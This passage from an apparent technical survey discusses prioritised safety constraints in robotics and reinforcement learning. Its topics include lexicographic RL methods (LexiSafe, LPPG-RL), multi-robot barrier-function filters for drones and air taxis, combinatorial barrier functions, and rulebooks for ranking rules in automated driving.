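Yang and colleagues tested the multi-cost version on recorded data from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with one cost for crashes and one for speed. With crashes ranked first, the crash cost fell while the speed cost stayed fairly high. The speed cost then fell while the crash cost stayed within its budget, and then the reward rose with both costs still within budget. With speed ranked first, the two costs fell in the opposite order.

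The ranking determined the order in which the policy learned, but the final policy met both budgets under either ranking. Because the two costs were compatible, the test doesn't show which one LexiSafe would sacrifice if they conflicted.

Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with an ordinary offline learner that maximised the reward minus a weighted sum of the costs. They fixed the weight on speed at 1 and tried crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. None produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight didn't reliably reduce crashes. LexiSafe's advantage is hard to attribute to the ranking alone, because LexiSafe also adjusts its penalties during training, while the ordinary learner's weights stayed fixed. A learner with adjustable penalties and no ranking would have been a better comparison.

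Other evidence does suggest that fixed weights are hard to choose. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a game-like environment and tried seven penalty weights for each constraint. Only two of the 49 combinations for two constraints, and none of the 343 for three, gave a policy that met the constraints and did the task well. More careful tuning may not help, because *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a constrained problem whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce.

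Yang and colleagues also ran the single-cost version on 12 simulated tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for offline safe RL. Five limit a robot's velocity, and seven involve running or circling. A method is within budget on a task if its normalised cost is below 1. The table compares LexiSafe with the two other methods that stayed within budget on all 12 tasks.

| Method | Velocity tasks: reward | Velocity tasks: cost | Running and circling: reward | Running and circling: cost |
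|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward on average, but its cost was higher than LSPC-O's on 11 of the 12 tasks. On a swimming-robot task, its cost reached 0.92, just under the limit of 1 below which Yang and colleagues count all costs as equally safe. A designer who wanted the lowest cost would prefer FISOR.

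### Correcting the direction of each update

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) enforces the priority order at each network update instead of in phases. Its opening example is a lane change with three subtasks, in descending priority: avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and regulating speed.

For each subtask i, the method estimates the gradient g_i, the direction in which to change the network's weights to improve that subtask fastest. It then chooses the actual direction of change, d, by solving

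minimise ‖d − g_M‖² subject to g_i·d ≥ −ε_i for every subtask i

where g_M is the gradient of the lowest-ranked subtask and ε_i is a tolerance, normally zero. This has the same form as a safety filter, with a change to the network in place of a command. The policy follows the lowest-ranked subtask's gradient as closely as it can without making any subtask worse, at least to a first approximation.

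Suppose the network has two weights, and the gradient for avoiding collisions is (1, 0). If the gradient for speed is (−1, 1), the method removes the part that would increase collisions and moves along (0, 1). If the gradient for speed is (−1, 0), directly opposed to the one for avoiding collisions, the nearest allowed update is zero, and training stalls.

To get past this, Qiu and colleagues draw a random number N before each update and consider only the top N subtasks. If the update is still zero, they drop the lowest-ranked of these subtasks and try again. In the second case above, this leaves only collisions, and the policy moves along (1, 0). The random draw also keeps early training from being used entirely on low-ranked subtasks.

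All the experiments use a point moving in a plane, which had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle, and reach one or two goals behind it. With two goals, swapping their ranks changed which side of the obstacle the point usually passed. After a million training steps, with results averaged over ten runs, LPPG-RL completed every subtask in all three set-ups. Two earlier lexicographic methods, LPA and LPPO, each failed at least one subtask in every set-up. In the one-goal task, both earned more reward for reaching the goal (714 and 740, against 427 for LPPG-RL) but hit the obstacle. Without the random draw, LPPG-RL hit the obstacle in the one-goal task and favoured the lower-ranked goal in both two-goal tasks.

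As in the MetaDrive test, one policy could complete every subtask, so none had to be permanently sacrificed. LPPG-RL scored between 96 and 98 on the top-ranked subtask, staying within the map, while LPPO scored 100. A strict lexicographic comparison would therefore prefer LPPO, regardless of how either method handled the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute LPPG-RL's shortfall to random exploration and count the subtask as complete.

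### Which preferences call for a lexicographic objective

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, ask when a designer's preferences require a ranking in the first place. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which concern preferences between lotteries, or gambles over outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
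- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Preferences that satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are equivalent to maximising the expected value of a single number. In 1954, Hausner proved that without the Continuity axiom, the single number becomes a list of numbers, compared lexicographically.

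Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which posits an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the list has exactly two entries. The designer first compares the probabilities of staying safe, and compares expected utilities only if those probabilities are equal.

A single reward can't reproduce a fixed priority order in general. Suppose a fast, safe trip scores 1, a slow, safe trip 0 and a crash −1,000,000. A fast trip with a one in two million chance of a crash then has an expected score of about 0.5, which beats the slow trip, even though the slow trip should rank higher under Safety First. A larger penalty lowers the crash probability below which the fast trip scores higher, but not to zero.

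Scores that aren't expected values can't represent the priority order either. For each probability of staying safe, the scores for trips from slow to fast would need their own interval, entirely above the intervals for all lower probabilities. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so such intervals can't exist for every probability.

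Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may still be enough in a known, fixed environment. If the three policies in the car example are the only options and each minute of speeding has a weight of 1, any weight above 1.5 on collisions makes keeping pace with the traffic the best policy.

They extend the result to sequences of events, assuming that past events don't affect preferences about future ones. In a finite problem with discounting, a single deterministic policy is then optimal from every starting state. Budgets don't guarantee such a policy. If the car had to minimise speeding with at most one collision per 100 trips, its best plan would be to toss a coin before each trip and either keep pace or drive at the in-between speed.

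The axioms rule out unranked constraints, because Completeness requires every pair of lotteries to be comparable. Shakerinava and colleagues also say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

### When the top criterion takes everything

The standard objection to lexicographic objectives is that the second criterion rarely matters, because two policies almost never tie exactly on a real-valued cost. For example, if driving more slowly always lowered crash risk a little, a car that ranked crash risk first would end up parked.

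Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, demonstrate this with TierCEM, a planner that applies priorities to sampled plans. A point robot had to follow a lane to its goal, but a forbidden region lay across the lane. When progress ranked last, the robot could satisfy both safety constraints, staying in the lane and avoiding the region, by standing still. An existing method that puts all constraints before the task, without ranking them, never reached the goal in 20 runs. With progress ranked first, TierCEM reached the goal in all 20 runs under either order of the safety constraints, and violated only the lower-ranked one. But this ranks progress above both safety constraints, which few designers would accept for a robot working around people.

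Roy and colleagues had a similar problem in training. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that their agent, when given five constraints at once, met them all but failed at its task. It did better once they added another constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

The usual reply to the objection is to add thresholds, so that a criterion stops counting once its value is good enough. Rulebooks for automated driving can also apply thresholds to risk. LexiSafe's budgets are absolute thresholds, which a policy may be unable to reach. Qiu and colleagues instead start from a definition that accepts any policy within ε_i of the best achievable value, so some policy always qualifies. They object that earlier methods needed prior knowledge and repeated tuning to set such thresholds.

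Thresholds also allow training to improve lower-ranked goals by using up the margin on higher-ranked ones, as happened with LexiSafe on the benchmark. Like the driving controller's tyre-slip limit, a threshold can't be exceeded even slightly. If the limit is one collision per 100 trips, a rate of 1.01 is unacceptable while 0.99 is fine.

### Averages over episodes and single steps

Like a single budget, these rankings apply only to averages over whole episodes. Suppose that once in 1,000 trips the car has to either collide or briefly exceed the speed limit, and the designers have ranked avoiding collisions above obeying the limit. A policy that obeys the limit and crashes each time adds only 0.1 collisions per 100 trips. If this raises its average from 0.5 to 0.6, it is still within the budget of 1. The policy then satisfies the ranking on average, even though it violates the ranking every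 time the conflict occurs.

A strict ranking without thresholds would penalise those crashes, but training may include too few of them for the policy to learn from. To enforce the order at a particular step, designers still need a mechanism that runs at that step, such as a hierarchical QP applied to the policy's output.

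## A robot team that ranks conflicts by urgency

The driving controller's designers could rank its three obstacles because someone had decided which mattered more. In a team of identical robots, each pair has the same kind of constraint, which is to stay a set distance apart. Four robots have six such constraints and sixteen have 120. There is no reason to rank one pair above another in advance, and two robots about to collide now may be far apart ten seconds later.

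A designer can still impose a fixed order by ranking the robots instead of the constraints. In *Robust multirobot coordination using priority encoded homotopic constraints* (2013), a robot drives at full throttle unless that might put it in the way of a higher-ranked robot, in which case it brakes as hard as it can. This only works if the robots can give way by braking, so it doesn't work for aircraft that need forward speed to stay up.

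### Safe in pairs, unsafe in threes

Three robots in a narrow corridor have to stay at least 1 metre apart. Each can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. Robot 1 is standing still. Robot 2 is 2.75 metres to its left and robot 3 is 2.75 metres to its right, and both are driving towards it at 2 metres per second.

Braking from that speed takes 2 metres, so robots 2 and 3 can each stop 0.75 metres from where robot 1 is standing. Robot 1 has time to move 25 centimetres to the right, as it must to stay a metre from robot 2, but to stay a metre from robot 3 it has to move the same distance to the left. Any two robots could keep their distance if the third weren't there, but robots 2 and 3 will stop at most 1.5 metres apart, and robot 1 needs 2 metres between them.

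Control theorists call such a state a leaky corner. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, give an example with simulated air taxis. Two taxis on converging courses passed each other safely. When a third joined them, the taxis came closer than the minimum distance, even though each pair on its own could have stayed safe from its starting state. Finding the states that are safe for all three requires analysing their joint motion, which has more dimensions than a pair's, and doing this for every possible group in a large team is intractable.

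### Measuring urgency

Choi and colleagues combine a learned policy with a rule that picks the most urgent neighbour and a filter that acts on that neighbour alone. For robots i and j, let V_ij be the closest they will come to each other if both do everything they can to stay apart from now on. With r as the required distance, the barrier function is

b_ij = V_ij − r

A smaller b_ij means a more urgent pair. In the corridor, robots 1 and 2 could stay 1.75 metres apart if robot 1 accelerated away while robot 2 braked, so b₁₂ is 0.75. Robots 2 and 3 could stay only 1.5 metres apart, so b₂₃ is 0.5. Robots 2 and 3 are the more urgent pair, even though they are twice as far apart as robots 1 and 2, because they are closing twice as fast.

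V depends on the robots' relative position, their speeds and, for air taxis, their headings. The researchers calculated it in advance by solving a partial differential equation, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor for the air taxi. While moving, each robot looks up b for every neighbour within sensing range and picks the neighbour with the smallest value. It then solves

minimise ‖u_i − u_i,policy‖² + ‖u_j − u_j,policy‖² subject to b_ij′ ≥ −κb_ij, and both commands within the actuator limits

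If two robots pick each other, they solve the same program and each applies its own half of the solution. The program contains only one barrier condition, so no two can conflict. The filter ignores the other neighbours during that step, whereas a hierarchical QP would still reduce the lower-ranked violations as far as possible. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) keeps every pair in the program and sets the slack weights by urgency, so that any remaining violation falls mostly on the less critical pairs.

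### What the filter guarantees

Two robots that start with b_ij ≥ 0 and both follow the filter will stay at least r apart, provided the model of their motion is accurate. For larger groups, Choi and colleagues prove a weaker result using a second value, the smallest distance two robots will reach if one tries to stay away and the other tries to get as close as it can. When this value is at least r, either robot can keep the two at least r apart without the other's help. If the value is below r for at most one of robot i's neighbours, and that neighbour still has b_ij ≥ 0, some commands will keep robot i safe from all its neighbours. Robot i coordinates with that one neighbour, and the others keep clear whatever robot i does.

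The proof covers only robot i's own distances. Two of its neighbours might still collide with each other while avoiding robot i, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee holds only for pairs. The selection rule can also leave a robot relying on cooperation it may not get. If robot 2 picks robot 1 but robot 1 picks robot 3, robot 1 carries out its half of a different program from the one robot 2 is using.

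Because the filter is reliable only for pairs, the policy has to learn to avoid larger encounters. The researchers train it with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several robots learn a task together. They define a conflict radius r_c, beyond which a robot can keep its distance whatever the other does. For a small drone with a safety distance of 0.5 metres, it is 1 metre. For an air taxi with a safety distance of about 670 metres, it is about 1.4 kilometres. When two or more neighbours are inside the radius, the policy loses

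Σ max(0, r_c − d_j) · max(0, −p_j·v_j)

Here d_j is the distance to neighbour j, and p_j and v_j are its relative position and velocity. The second factor is zero for a neighbour that is moving away. A single neighbour inside the radius adds no penalty, because the filter can handle it.

The policy trains without a filter or penalty for the first half of training, so it can learn the task freely. The filter is then turned on with a safety distance of zero, which grows to its full value as training continues. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) also trains robots under a filter but removes it afterwards. Its central filter covers the whole team and uses penalised slack when constraints conflict.

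### Results with drones and air taxis

In simulation, Choi and colleagues trained their layered method on teams of four drones and compared it with DG-PPO, which learns its own barrier function without a model of the drones, and with a filter that uses a simpler, hand-designed barrier function. With four drones, all three methods almost always kept the required distance. With eight drones that had to cross over between two lines, drones were too close together in 9.1% of the recorded data with DG-PPO and 8.8% with the hand-designed filter. With the layered method, no drones came too close in 25 runs, and every drone reached its goal. The layered method had an advantage over DG-PPO because it used a model of how the drones move.

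The researchers also varied the training while keeping the filter on during the tests. With six drones, gradually introducing the filter during training cut the share of data with several drones inside the conflict radius from 21.9% to 16.9%. Adding the conflict penalty reduced it further, to 15.1%. Penalising the policy for every correction by the filter cut it to 6.9%, but the drones became so cautious that they reached an average of only 1.74 of their three waypoints, compared with 2.42. In a test with three drones, the policy trained without any penalty was slightly faster than the proposed one (16.1 seconds against 16.9), so the penalty seems to matter more in larger teams.

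Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they can't fly slower than 30 metres per second and they turn slowly. The simulations used traffic estimates for the San Francisco Bay Area and required taxis to stay at least 1,500 feet (about 457 metres) apart. In one scenario, eight taxis merged into a single corridor, and in the other, sixteen flew along two crossing corridors. The table gives averages over 25 runs. "Too close" is the percentage of recorded data with taxis nearer to each other than the required distance.

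| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios. It was also clearly safer in the merging scenario, but in the crossing scenario the policy trained without a filter was almost as safe. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the violations there. No version eliminated violations, which is expected because the guarantee covers only pairs.

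In the hardware test, three Crazyflie drones had to fly through two shared waypoints and land. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the proposed policy and in 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. With the second policy, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were passing through, so that drone had to return and try again. The paper reports one time for each policy. A motion-capture system, rather than onboard sensors, supplied the drones' positions.

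### Whether the most urgent pair causes the conflict

A small barrier value shows that two robots are in danger, but not why the feasible set is empty. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) collected 52 infeasible moments from simulations with 6 to 16 robots and tried relaxing one pair's constraint in each. Relaxing the closest pair or the pair with the smallest barrier value restored a feasible command in only 4% to 6% of cases. They then applied a version of the nonnegative-we
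ights test described earlier for the robot between a wall and a follower. Relaxing a pair that received a positive weight in this test restored a feasible command in 94% of cases.

The result shows that urgency is a poor guide to which pair is causing a conflict. This doesn't contradict the layered method, which uses the smallest value to choose which pair to protect, not which pair to relax. In most of the 52 cases, the test gave weight to only one pair, which means that pair's condition alone required more than its two robots' actuators could deliver. No priority order can satisfy such a condition. V already accounts for the actuator limits, so the layered method should avoid this problem as long as b_ij stays at or above zero.

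Sah and Keshavan also found that many conflicts came from how robots shared the work of avoiding each other. When each robot in a pair took half of the responsibility, at least one robot had no feasible command in about 50% of control steps. A central filter that commanded all the robots together had no solution in only 6% to 7% of steps. Recalculating the shares at every step lowered the 50% figure to about 6%. In teams of unequal robots, the recalculation cut runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. The calculation needs the state of the whole team, and each robot has to receive its shares from the computer that does it.

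### Requiring only some constraints to hold

Unranked constraints can also be treated as interchangeable. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, require that at least r of p constraints hold at any time, regardless of which. (Here r is a count, not a distance.) They sort the values b₁ to b_p and call the r-th largest the pivot, h. If h is at least zero, at least r constraints hold. With a linear gain, every constraint k then gets the condition

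b_k′ ≥ −κ(h + |b_k − h|)

This is the ordinary barrier condition for constraints at or above the pivot. The condition is looser for constraints below the pivot and allows b_k to become negative.

Suppose three robots guard a room and at least two must stay inside. Let b_k be robot k's distance from the exit, negative once it has left, and let κ be 1 per second. Robots A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0.2 metres from the exit, so the pivot is B's value, 1. A may approach the exit at up to 3 metres per second, B at up to 1 and C at up to 1.8. C can therefore leave, whereas an ordinary barrier condition would limit it to 0.2. B then has to slow down as it nears the exit and can't follow. If C comes back and moves further inside than B, C's value becomes the pivot and B can leave.

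The filter needs only one condition for each original constraint, however many combinations would be acceptable. Ong and colleagues simulated eleven robots patrolling two L-shaped areas, with at least four robots required in each. Their filter used 132 conditions, whereas listing the acceptable combinations would have required 5,448. The robots met the requirement throughout the simulation. The filter isn't guaranteed to find a command that satisfies every condition, because the conditions apply even to constraints that the robots are already violating. Feasibility is less of a problem when each constraint concerns a different robot with its own command. The researchers leave a full account of feasibility to future work.

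The method suits redundant requirements, where any of several options will do. *Steering with Contingencies* (Lishkova, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated aircraft with six possible runways. The aircraft flew towards one runway while keeping at least two within reach. When the researchers shortened the available time so that the aircraft could not reach the chosen runway, it diverted to another. Their proof assumes smoother functions than such problems usually have.

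Requiring only some of the constraints to hold doesn't suit constraints that each protect someone. In the corridor, requiring two of the three distances to hold would give the robots a feasible command but also allow them to violate the third. The pivot rule loosens the constraints with the smallest values, which are the ones the layered method would protect first. That makes sense for guards or spare runways, since a robot that is almost out of the room is the obvious one to release, but for collisions it would loosen the constraint on the pair in the most danger.

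### Abrupt switches and missing records

When urgency sets the order, a small movement can change which constraint the filter enforces. In the corridor, robot 1 is equally threatened from both sides. If it prioritizes avoiding robot 2 and moves right, robot 3 becomes more urgent, so at the next step it may prioritize avoiding robot 3 and move left. It could keep reversing near the middle and end up too close to both robots, much as it would with equal slack weights, though here the split violation is unintended.

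*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a similar problem, called chattering, in which a filter alternates between passing a command through and correcting it. Rapid changes like these can take the robot outside the range where its model is accurate, weakening the filter's guarantee. Combinatorial barrier functions are less prone to sudden switches because their conditions change continuously as one constraint overtakes another. Ong and colleagues prove that their filter's command is also continuous, as long as the conditions can be met with some margin.

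Some memory also helps. *Decentralized Goal Assignment and Safe Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks* (2014) uses hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for switching to another control policy and the threshold for switching back, to rule out endless switching. A robot could likewise keep prioritising its current neighbour until another is more urgent by a set margin, though it would react slightly later. In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot stores the safe region it used one step earlier and always has a manoeuvre that takes it to a safe resting state within its current region.

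A changing order is also harder to examine after an accident. With a fixed order, investigators can read in the specification which constraint the designers meant to protect. When urgency sets the order, they need a log of every robot's barrier values and chosen neighbour at each step, and the log would still show only which pair was closest to violating its limit. V describes only how the robots move, so an air taxi with four passengers gets no more protection than an empty one unless the designers add their own ranking.

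## Rulebooks for automated driving: rules that need not be ranked against each other

The rules for a self-driving car come from traffic law, ethics, questions of liability and local custom. People agree on some priorities among these rules, such as protecting human life over obeying lane markings, but leave many others open. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to write down the agreed priorities without inventing the rest. They used it to specify the behaviour of the cars they were developing at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

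### Rules that score whole trajectories

A rule in a rulebook gives every trajectory a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. The trajectory covers the whole drive, including how everyone else on the road moves, so a rule scores outcomes rather than limiting a single command as a barrier condition does.

The scores have to distinguish small violations from large ones. If a rule for a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour scored 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that had to exceed the limit would score the same however fast it went. Censi and colleagues recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can.

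A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a preorder on them, so two rules can be ranked, level or unranked. Trajectories are then compared like this:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better than y on some strictly higher-ranked rule

If x is at least as good as y but y isn't at least as good as x, then x is strictly better than y. When the rules have a total order, this is lexicographic comparison.

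In the background section's example of the car and the cyclist, collision avoidance ranks above both lane keeping and passing clearance, but nobody has ranked those two against each other. The car has three possible trajectories. The table scores collisions by impact speed in metres per second and the other two rules in tens of centimetres.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lane keeping | Passing clearance |
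|---|---|---|---|
| a: crosses the lane line by 20 centimetres | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b: passes 30 centimetres too close | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| c: hits the cyclist at 1 metre per second | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Trajectory a is worse than c only on lane keeping, and it is better on collision, which ranks higher, so a is at least as good as c. But c is not at least as good as a, because c is worse on collision and no rule ranks above collision. Therefore a beats c. The same reasoning, with passing clearance in place of lane keeping, shows that b beats c.

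Neither trajectory a nor trajectory b ranks above the other. Trajectory a is worse on lane keeping, and only a better score on a higher-ranked rule could make up for that. Collision is the only higher-ranked rule, and the two trajectories are equal on it. Trajectory a is better on passing clearance, but that rule doesn't rank above lane keeping. The same reasoning applies to b, with lane keeping and passing clearance swapped.

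There are two linear extensions. If lane keeping comes second and passing clearance third, b is preferred because it stays in its lane. If the order of these two rules is reversed, a is preferred.

Giving lane keeping and passing clearance the same rank would still leave a and b incomparable, because only a strictly higher-ranked rule can make up for a worse score. To trade one violation against the other, the designers also need a formula that combines the two scores.

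A planner that chooses arbitrarily between incomparable trajectories can end up with a worse one than it started with. Suppose a fourth trajectory, d, scores (0, 2.5, 0). The rulebook ranks a above d, but b is incomparable with both. A planner that recalculates many times a second could then switch from a to b, and later from b to d, which is worse than a, without either switch violating the rulebook.

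### No trajectory is forbidden

The robot between the wall and the follower had no speed that satisfied both barrier conditions. A rulebook can't produce an empty set like this, because its rules score trajectories rather than forbid them. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, so even if every possible outcome is terrible, the car still has to take the least terrible one.

With a finite number of trajectories, at least one is not beaten by any other. If every trajectory were beaten by another, some of them would form a cycle, which the comparison rules out. With infinitely many trajectories, an unbeaten one exists if the scores vary continuously and the set of trajectories is closed and bounded. Similar conditions apply to the prioritized intersection of sets of commands.

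An unbeaten trajectory may not be a good one. For example, c would be unbeaten if a and b were unavailable. The car's physical limits still determine which trajectories are possible. A rulebook only ranks trajectories, so the car needs a separate planner to find them.

### Rankings on a test car

Censi and colleagues tried several rulebooks in the planner of a Renault Zoe set up for driving on the left. In one test, the car had to overtake a stationary vehicle, and the original rulebook left lane keeping and clearance unranked, like the pair above. Ranking lane keeping first produced a planned path that stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle, while ranking clearance first produced one that crossed the lane boundary.

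Another test made a collision unavoidable. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was moving at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the best plan was to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down.

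The researchers then split the collision rule in two, giving avoiding collisions where the car would be at fault priority over avoiding those caused by others. The best plan was now to stay in the lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which reduced the car's liability but meant a faster impact. Both rulebooks put avoiding collisions first, so agreeing that "safety comes first" would not have been enough to choose between them.

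### Adding rankings and rules

Censi and colleagues describe three ways to make a rulebook more specific while keeping every preference it already contains:

- **Priority refinement** adds a ranking between rules. Ranking lane keeping above passing clearance makes b beat a, while both still beat c.
- **Rule aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one. The merged score has to rise whenever either original score rises and the other stays the same. A weighted sum with positive weights qualifies.
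- **Rule augmentation** adds a new rule below all the others.

These operations let regulators write a base rulebook that several countries share, and each country can then add its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Aggregation requires deciding how much of one violation is equivalent to how much of another. If the designers give lane keeping and passing clearance equal rank and add the scores, a gets 2 and b gets 3, so a is preferred. If they count lane violations double, a gets 4 and b is preferred. In one of the tests on the Zoe, the merged rule combined penalties for changing lanes close to a junction and for turning away from the lane's direction, and changing the weight on turning changed the planned path.

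The restriction to the lowest level limits how useful augmentation is. A new rule at the bottom can only separate trajectories whose scores were identical before, while a rule placed anywhere else can overturn existing preferences. Suppose a regulator adds a rule about scaring farm animals and doesn't rank it against the others. If trajectory a scares a horse and trajectory c doesn't, a no longer beats c, even though c hits a cyclist. Placing the new rule below the collision rule would prevent this, but it could still change comparisons that depend on lane keeping or passing clearance. The rulebook's authors therefore have to recheck their earlier preferences after adding a safety rule.

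### From a partial ranking to a computation

A rulebook may leave trajectories a and b incomparable, but the car has to drive one of them. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) report in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* that Censi and colleagues ordered trajectories by listing every total order compatible with the rulebook. Their overtaking example had two such orders. Listing them becomes impractical as the number of unranked rules grows. The list also shows which trajectory ranks best under each order but not which order to use. On nuTonomy's cars, developers added rankings until they had a total order, which the planner used.

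Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by not allowing unranked pairs of rules. They sort the rules into priority classes and rank the classes in a total order, so any two rules either have equal priority or one outranks the other. To compare two trajectories, they first find the highest class that each violates. The trajectory whose highest violated class ranks lower is better. If both have the same highest violated class, the trajectory with the smaller maximum violation score in that class is better. In one of their examples, lane keeping and the speed limit share a class. Two trajectories avoid a collision but break rules in this class, with maximum scores of 0.35 and 0.4, so the first is better.

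Such a comparison only makes sense if the scores share a common scale. Xiao and colleagues normalise every score to between 0 and 1, which sets how much a point on one rule counts relative to a point on another. In the cyclist example, dividing lane scores by 4 and clearance scores by 10 gives 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b, so b wins with the lower score. Without the division, a would win with 2 against 3.

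The comparison rule also treats two trajectories as equivalent when they have the same largest score in the highest class they violate, even if one is much worse on the other rules in that class or on every rule in lower classes.

### Relaxing rules class by class

Xiao and colleagues turn the rules into barrier conditions and search for a trajectory. The car's commands are jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and steering acceleration.

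1. Enforce all the rules as hard constraints and simulate the whole scenario, solving one QP per time step.
2. If some QP has no solution, go back to the start and relax the lowest class, with slack on its rules and a penalty on the slack.
3. If that fails too, relax the second-lowest class alone, then the two lowest together, and continue through all combinations until every QP has a solution.

Three classes give eight combinations, and twelve give 4,096. The last combination relaxes all the rules, so only the vehicle's own limits can then make the problem infeasible. Most QPs took under 0.01 seconds in MATLAB, but the method must rerun the scenario for every combination it tries.

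Barrier conditions need smooth functions, but the distance between two rectangular vehicles isn't smooth, because the closest points can jump from a corner to an edge. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with discs and keep the discs apart. The discs stick out slightly beyond the rectangles, so the constraints are a little stricter than necessary.

Trying the second-lowest class alone before the two lowest together can give the wrong answer. Suppose minimum speed is in the lowest class and lane keeping is in the next. When the method relaxes only lane keeping, the car still has to maintain the minimum speed, so it may leave its lane further than it would if it could also slow down. If the method finds a trajectory this way, it stops, even if that trajectory violates lane keeping, the more important rule, more than necessary. The method also adds the penalties of classes it relaxes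 together into one objective, so the choice of weights matters again.

The researchers tested the method in simulation with eight rules. Minimum speed was in the lowest class, lane keeping and comfort were in the next lowest, and clearance from pedestrians had top priority. In the first scenario, the car couldn't keep the required distance from both a moving vehicle and a parked one, because these distances grow with speed. Relaxing the minimum speed was enough to resolve the conflict, with a violation score of 0.539. It was also enough in a second scenario with more pedestrians and parked vehicles, where the score was 0.646.

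In the third scenario, someone had just got out of a parked vehicle. With only the minimum speed relaxed, the car stopped behind the parked vehicle, which was the best result under the ranking. Xiao and colleagues thought this might not be desirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort. The car then drove round, with scores of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. This trajectory is worse under their ranking because it violates a higher class, so the ranking didn't match what they wanted in this situation.

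Xiao and colleagues also used the method to grade trajectories drawn by hand. A trajectory fails if the method finds a better one. In the first scenario, for example, a drawing with a minimum-speed score of 0.682 failed because 0.539 was possible. They note that a trajectory fails even if the alternative is only slightly better, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

All of these tests assume that the car knows in advance how everyone else will move. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, extends the method so that it can also run online. The car has a limited sensing range, plans a short way ahead and activates a rule only when it detects the road users or road features that the rule concerns. The longer version still requires any two rules to be either ranked or level.

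### Tolerances and uncertain outcomes

The third scenario might have turned out differently with a small tolerance on lane keeping. If scores up to 0.06 had counted as zero, driving round would have violated only the minimum-speed rule, and presumably by less than standing still did. Risk-aware rulebooks include such tolerances and also account for uncertainty about what other road users will do.

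In this version, which comes from Wongpiromsarn, one of the authors of the original rulebooks, each rule has a risk measure and a threshold. The measure turns the possible violation scores of a trajectory into a single number. It might be the average, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The rule then scores only the excess over the threshold:

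excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Trajectories are compared as before, with the excesses as scores. A trajectory with no excess on any rule counts as safe, and no other trajectory can rank above it. As in lexicographic RL, the thresholds let lower-ranked rules affect the choice, but being safer than the thresholds require doesn't improve a trajectory's score.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding pedestrians is the highest-priority rule, followed by keeping to the lane. Traffic flow and comfort come below both and are not ranked against each other. The collision score is the square of the impact speed. The car's actions affect the pedestrians, who may mistake braking for an invitation to cross.

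| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 metres per second | 0.1% | 225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | traffic flow 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | traffic flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | lane keeping 1 |

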